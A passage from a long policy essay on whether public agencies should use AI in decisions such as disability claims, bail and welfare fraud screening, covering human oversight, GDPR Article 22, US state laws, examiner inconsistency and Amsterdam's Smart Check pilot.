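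Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not made the decision to adopt such an unreliable tool.

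Ruth's examiner could end up in a similar position. He doesn't choose the software, its settings or how many claims he must finish each day. If the software's summary omits the surgeon's note and he signs the refusal, the office can say he should have read all 1,000 pages. Kentucky's judges had more protection because the legislature had publicly adopted the recommendation. A reviewer is in a much worse position if his managers expect him to follow the software but deny responsibility when he does.

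More broadly, Green argues that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. An agency can praise its software for being more accurate than people, then answer complaints about it by saying a person makes the decision. He sees the same problem in the ruling on Eric Loomis's sentence, where the court relied on judges' discretion to guard against a bad COMPAS score. If a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't make a bad score reliable.

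This is a convincing argument against using human review as an excuse for poor software. It doesn't show that human review always fails, and Green himself cites an evaluation in Pennsylvania in which child-welfare staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. The clinicians in Medicare's WISeR trial also seem to have approved many requests that had failed the AI's assessment. Green proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that their reviewers can do their job. Agencies could use the system only after public review and approval.

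### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Because the right covers only fully automated decisions, a company could try to escape the rule by paying someone to click "accept" on each one. European regulators have therefore said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

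How often a reviewer agrees with the software is, on its own, a poor test of whether the reviewer is really deciding, though some guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that they aren't. If software is right 98% of the time and a reviewer overrules it in 10% of cases, at least four-fifths of those overrides are mistakes. A low override rate can mean that the reviewer isn't looking or that the software is good, and only checking the cases can show which.

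The EU's Court of Justice addressed another way around Article 22 in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman refused a loan asked how it had scored her, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender might be unable to explain the score. The test is what determines the outcome in practice, so a score can fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee makes the final decision.

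Britain has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with a rule that generally allows solely automated decisions, provided people are told about them and can comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so a claim like Ruth's would still have stronger protection than an ordinary loan application. For most other automated decisions, a human now gets involved only if someone asks, which saves work but depends on people knowing they can ask.

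Several American states have focused their rules on health insurance. Under a Nebraska law in force since January 2026, AI cannot be the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, goes further by requiring a medical director to personally review each such refusal, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Even this law doesn't say how long a review should take. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 refusals. That would be too little time to read a medical record, but Cigna disputed the account.

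Laws on dismissals have been harder to enact. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to gather and consider other evidence, such as a manager's assessment. The governor vetoed the bill, objecting partly that its notice requirements covered even harmless tools.

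### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to disagree. If an examiner can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a page and find a supervisor to reject one, tired examiners will accept too many. The office could ask for a short reason for either decision. Since ten careful reviews may catch more errors than a hundred quick ones, it could also review fewer routine approvals and spend the time on doubtful refusals.

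Ruth's examiner also needs evidence that did not come from the software. He should be able to open the surgeon's note, and to telephone Ruth and ask how long she can sit. It may help if he records his own view before seeing the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, and it would also show the office how often the software changes an examiner's mind. But the examiner then has to do most of the work himself, so an office might reserve this procedure for difficult claims and a random sample of easy ones.

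Examiners who are allowed to overrule the software must also be protected from blame. An examiner who overrules it for a good reason will sometimes be wrong, and so will one who follows it. If managers investigate only the mistaken overrides, staff will learn to agree with the software. The managers who chose the system should answer publicly for its errors, and should treat a reasonable override that went wrong like any other reasonable decision.

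Finally, reviewers need to find out how their decisions turned out. A bail judge never learns which jailed defendants would have behaved well, so she may draw the wrong lesson from experience. A court could show judges how their releases compare with the algorithm's at the same release rate. It might even limit overrides by judges who do badly, but it would need a lot of data to do so fairly. Angelova and colleagues estimated how many judges did worse than the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

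Disability examiners get even less feedback. Their office could add test files with known mistakes, such as a summary that leaves out a surgeon's note, to the ordinary queue. If examiners catch 18 of 20, the office has some reason to trust their review. If they catch only two, it should stop telling claimants like Ruth that a human check protects them until it has fixed the software or the working conditions.

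## Does refusing AI preserve slow and unequal institutions?

An agency that turns down AI will decide Ruth Dacey's claim the way it does now. She'll wait for months and get an answer that depends partly on who picks up her file. Defenders of AI therefore argue that refusing it also harms people. They say existing institutions do harm through delay and inconsistency, mostly to people with little money or time, and that anyone who blocks an improvement is partly responsible for the harm that continues. The New York bail simulation gave some support to the claim about inconsistency, and asylum and disability cases provide more evidence.

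### Luck, delay and paperwork

In San Francisco's immigration court, one judge granted 97.1% of asylum claims over six years and another granted 4.8%, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In New York, judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. These raw rates overstate how much the outcome depends on which judge hears the case, because some judges see more detained people, more people without lawyers or more people from countries whose claims usually fail. But these differences are unlikely to explain all of a 90-point gap. In 2007, New York judges' refusal rates already ranged from 9.5% to 91.6%, according to TRAC.

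The outcome of an asylum claim also depends on the year of the hearing. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges refused 94% of claims in June 2026. The government has replaced many judges, but of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, three-quarters also refused a larger share at the end than at the start. If nearly every judge refuses nearly everyone, the gap between judges will shrink, but that will not make their decisions more accurate. Software trained to copy the decisions of 2026 would likewise be consistent because it refused nearly everyone.

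Disability examiners differ less, but researchers have measured the differences more carefully. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) compared strict and lenient examiners at Social Security. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, chance determined which examiner each person got. After adjustment for age, type of health problem and other features of the case, examiners' approval rates had a standard deviation of about six percentage points, Maestas told Congress (ThinkAdvisor, 2012). If the average examiner approved 35% of claims, an applicant might have a 29% chance with a fairly strict examiner and a 41% chance with a fairly lenient one. The law firm TCNF, citing this research, says the uncertainty is greatest for young people, low earners and people with mental impairments. At the appeal stage, GAO's *Social Security Disability*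 (2017) estimated that a typical claim's chance of approval could vary by as much as 46 percentage points between judges.

Some of this variation helps people. In the Dutch disability system, an algorithm lists jobs that an applicant could supposedly still do, and a human assessor can reject jobs that seem unrealistic. *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* (Garcia-Gomez, 2023) found that assessors treated low earners less consistently than high earners. But among applicants just above a benefit threshold, low earners were also more likely to have reached it because an assessor had rejected some of the algorithm's jobs. Applying the algorithm's list strictly would have removed this help along with the inconsistency.

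About 30,000 people died in fiscal 2023 while waiting for a decision on a Social Security disability claim or appeal, out of more than 1.6 million who were waiting on average, according to Nextgov's *30,000 died in fiscal 2023 waiting for disability decisions from Social Security* (2024). Senator Sanders's office, a critic of the present administration, puts the 2017 figure at 10,000, when the average wait for a first decision was about half as long. Many applicants are gravely ill, so faster decisions would not have saved everyone who died, and some were probably not eligible. But faster decisions could have given those who were eligible money to live on in their last months.

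In 2024, applicants who asked the agency to reconsider a refusal waited another 230 days on average, almost exactly as long as for the first decision (ThinkAdvisor, 2024). The agency says first decisions have since become faster, but *Social Security unraveling* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) reports that it removed its processing times from its website in June 2025, which made its performance harder to check.

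Other people never apply, or they give up partway. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when Social Security closed local offices that helped people apply. Applications from the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%. The larger fall in recipients suggests that the people put off were more likely to qualify than those who still applied. The closures had the largest effect on people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

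Something similar may be happening now. Social Security has cut more than 7,100 jobs, and people submitted 7% fewer disability claims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. That drop doesn't prove that eligible people gave up, but Savin and colleagues interviewed 52 advocates who help claimants and heard about obstacles including unanswered phones, lost paperwork and AI chatbots that did not answer callers' questions.

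Delay is much easier to bear for someone with savings, who can pay her rent and perhaps a lawyer to chase her file. Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled and older people on low incomes, limits a recipient to $2,000 in assets, so an applicant who qualifies has almost nothing to live on while she waits.

### Is a faster system worth some extra mistakes?

Delay could do more harm than a large number of mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that new software shortens the wait by six months for 70,000 eligible claimants. It also wrongly refuses 2,000 people whom examiners would have approved, and each of them goes without the benefit for 24 months. The faster decisions save 420,000 person-months of waiting (70,000 × 6), while the wrongful refusals add 48,000 person-months without the benefit (2,000 × 24). The software would still reduce the total time people go without the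 benefit if it wrongly refused 17,000 people instead of 2,000.

This calculation treats every month without money as equally bad. But Social Security generally pays successful claimants for much of the time they waited, so many get the money late instead of never. Someone who wins an appeal against a wrongful refusal can also get back pay, but someone who gives up and applies again two years later may not.

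The next table measures harm in months without money that the agency never pays for. It assumes that a month the agency pays for later does a tenth as much harm.

| What happens to the 2,000 people | Harm avoided by faster decisions | Harm from extra refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All win on appeal and get back pay | 42,000 | 4,800 |
| All apply again after 24 months, without back pay | 42,000 | 48,000 |
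| 1,500 apply again and 500 never do | 42,000 | 120,000 |

The last row assumes that all 500 people are Ruth's age and that each loses 14 years of benefits, until retirement age at 67. So the same software can do more good than harm, or the reverse, depending on how well the agency corrects its mistakes.

A tenth is probably too low for people without savings, since back pay cannot undo an eviction, treat an illness that has got worse, or help a claimant who has died. At the 2023 death rate among people waiting, about 650 of the 70,000 would die during the extra six months.

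The total also doesn't show who the 2,000 people are. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each claimant accepts a small extra risk in return for a quicker answer, and most might think that fair. But suppose the software fails to recognise one illness, and all 2,000 come from the 5,000 claimants who have it. Those claimants have a strong complaint, because they face a 40% chance of wrongful refusal so that others can have a faster decision.

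An agency can measure its queue every month from its own records, but it may never count some of its mistakes, because a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges looks just like a correct one. Managers who compare only what they can easily count will tend to favour speed.

### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues make the strongest general case for refusal in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). The term "predictive optimization" covers systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, compiled 47 examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen reports of child maltreatment. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless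 its developer can show how it avoids seven recurring flaws.

They think the flaws come from the method itself, not just from individual bad products. Developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but fixing a flaw often cancels the promised benefit. For example, if an institution gives everyone a proper way to challenge an automated decision, it needs staff to hear those challenges, which reduces the savings from automating.

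A correct prediction can also lead to a bad decision. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. But setting a higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A risk score doesn't measure how bail will affect the defendant, or whether a reminder about the court date would work better than jail.

Tools also often perform worse in new places. Wang and colleagues report that in some areas using the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of new violent crime was less than a tenth of that in the data used to build the tool. Its thresholds led to too much detention there. In Dane County, which used the same tool, the formula also recommended cash bail too readily, though nobody has shown that a mismatch with the original data was the reason.

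Many outcomes are hard to predict. The health technology company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A later independent study found a score of 0.63.

People may also respond to a scoring system by changing their behaviour in unwelcome ways. One proposed score would have helped allocate kidneys according to how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant. Younger patients tend to live longer, so people who needed a transplant later in life would have tended to score lower. People with kidney disease would therefore have had less reason to protect their kidneys for as long as possible.

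These are good reasons to doubt a developer's promises, but the argument doesn't cover software that applies existing rules or models that copy officials' past decisions, so it doesn't apply to most of the tools in Ruth's office. A program that summarises her medical records, for example, makes no prediction about her future. Wang and colleagues also accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. In their draft they called predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate, whereas in the abstract of the published version (2024) they say that it fails on its own terms. A tool can fail to deliver what its developer promised and still do better than a bad office. In the Colorado child-protection trial, for instance, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when social workers could see a predictive score.

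Their best reply is that an institution can use a simple formula instead of a complicated model or a tired official. They cite research showing that well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, are about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks.

### Amsterdam's fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a predictive system that would answer objections like these. Its caseworkers screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more applications with serious errors.

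Developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The city also consulted experts and a council that represents benefit recipients. The council called for an end to the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

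In early tests, the Smart Check model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Developers then reweighted the model's training cases until the gap between nationalities almost disappeared. Before the pilot, the city said in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose cases better than staff did.

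In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and neither claim held up. The model flagged more people for investigation and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. The bias had also changed direction. An audit in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

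The city could probably have stopped the model from flagging too many people by raising the score needed for a flag, since more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy" while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. The new bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If half of the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 146 women and 120 men, a difference of 26 people that could be luck.

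The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, which would have prevented the city from comparing the two on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center says a human also reviewed each application.

The project manager wanted perhaps another year of testing, but the city stopped the pilot in November 2023 and shelved the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city then went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Smart Check had wrongly flagged the same groups more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the city's choice "a decision to go back to the analog process".

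Amsterdam's pilot is good evidence that an institution can follow most of the standard advice on responsible AI and still end up with a model it can't defend, though it isn't evidence that the caseworkers were fairer. The pilot's safeguards did at least help the city find the problems before using the model more widely.

The model's opponents also wanted to change the old system. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council that had opposed the project, said its members had always considered the existing process discriminatory. They wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demands for documents and officials' distrust of claimants.

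### From "the system is bad" to "use AI"

An institution's failings justify buying AI only if the software fixes them, and does so better than anything else the institution could do with the same money. Perlman says critics should compare AI with real institutions. By the same reasoning, supporters should also compare it with reforms an institution could realistically make without it.

The most obvious reform is more staff. Social Security's waits grew as its workforce shrank, and an agency that cuts thousands of jobs can't fairly cite the resulting queue as proof that only software will help. The Department of Veterans Affairs hired thousands of extra processors before much of its backlog disappeared. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €535,000 on Smart Check, which would have paid seven caseworkers for a year at an assumed €75,000 each. But staff cost money every year and take time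 to train, and although hiring more examiners would shorten Ruth's wait, it wouldn't make their decisions more consistent.

Simpler rules could reduce delay and inconsistency. People who receive Supplemental Security Income must report changes to their bank accounts, marital status or living situation, and those who work must also submit pay stubs every month. Each requirement creates work for the agency and gives honest people another chance to make a mistake. Raising the $2,000 asset limit would remove many of these checks, although some money would go to people who need it less.

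An institution can also enrol people automatically. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (2025), Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner studied a Massachusetts health insurance programme that stopped enrolling some eligible people automatically and made them take one extra step. Enrolment fell by 33%, and the change disproportionately excluded poorer people. The City of Amsterdam describes a similar approach in a draft policy text. It automatically pays some households on supplementary welfare a flat amount in compensation instead of calculating exactly what they have lost, and looks at individual cases only where someone needs more.

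Automatic enrolment works when the government already holds the necessary facts, such as a family's income. It wouldn't help Ruth much, because no database shows how long she can sit. For a claim like hers, the realistic alternatives are more examiners, clearer rules about pain and perhaps a temporary payment while she waits. Software that gathered her records quickly could also help.

### Finding fraud or finding entitled people

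The argument from delay also depends on what an institution buys AI to do. Approving claims faster shortens the queue, but a fraud detector doesn't bring anyone's first payment forward and may delay some payments. At best, it spares honest people from unnecessary investigations, as Amsterdam hoped. Yet several of the systems described earlier, including Britain's Universal Credit model and Michigan's food-assistance tool, flag people the state may be overpaying. Governments have a financial reason to buy such tools, because catching overpayments saves money, while finding eligible people who never applied costs money, even though the benefit is meant for them.

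Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, an algorithmic fairness researcher, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Governments could also prevent many honest mistakes, for instance by pre-filling forms with information they already have.

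Shortly before it stopped the pilot, the City of Amsterdam (2023) told its auditors that giving up algorithms altogether would be neither possible nor desirable. Since July 2025 it has used a machine learning tool to help assess requests for local tax relief from residents with little money. The tool can advise an official to grant relief but never to refuse it, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* (2025). If the tool's confidence is low, an employee assesses the request in the usual way. If the tool advises granting relief and the official agrees, the resident doesn't have to send more documents.

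The city says that mistakes will cost it only small amounts, but it has published no results in the register. The tool could be unfair if it gave quick approvals mainly to one group and left everyone else to wait. But a resident it fails to identify is about as well off as before, whereas a wrong flag from Smart Check could send an investigator to someone's home.

### Is a new harm worse than an old one?

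Social Security will harm some people through its own actions whether or not it buys the software. It runs the queue Ruth is waiting in and owes her a decision, and if a human examiner wrongly refuses her, the agency has done that too. Many people feel that a harm caused by a new system is worse than an equal harm that an old one allows to continue. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between doing harm and allowing it, as when pushing someone into a river seems worse than failing to pull him out. That distinction fits public agencies badly because their old systems also do harm.

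A better reason to give extra weight to new harms is that they fall on different people than the existing harms do. The 2,000 people in the invented example would have received their benefits from human examiners, and the agency's change would make them worse off so that others could be paid sooner. They could fairly demand protection, such as quick appeals with back pay. But the 70,000 people waiting are entitled to their money too, and keeping the old system protects the 2,000 by making the 70,000 wait longer.

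In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect bias towards the status quo. To apply it here, suppose the agency already uses the software and someone suggests returning to human examiners. The agency would wrongly refuse 2,000 fewer people, but 70,000 eligible claimants would each wait six months longer. Anyone who would reject that suggestion but also opposes introducing the software needs to explain why the two cases differ.

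There can be good reasons to refuse AI. Switching is expensive, examiners' skills are hard to rebuild once lost, and a forecast about an untested system is less reliable than the records of an old one. But a careful pilot reduces that uncertainty, so uncertainty can't justify refusal indefinitely.

Wang and colleagues place the burden of proof on developers and the institutions that use their systems. This is a sensible starting point, because these groups have the data and the money and are proposing the change. The evidence required should depend on how badly a mistake would harm someone. A tool that can only recommend tax relief needs less testing than one that can trigger a fraud investigation.

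But if only new systems have to be tested, an old one can go on harming people without anyone measuring the harm. Institutions should therefore publish the same figures for old and new systems, including waiting times, wrongful refusals and differences between groups. Officials who reject a tool should also have to say what they will do instead for the people waiting, and by when. When the Pulitzer Center published its account in June 2025, Amsterdam had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its human caseworkers.
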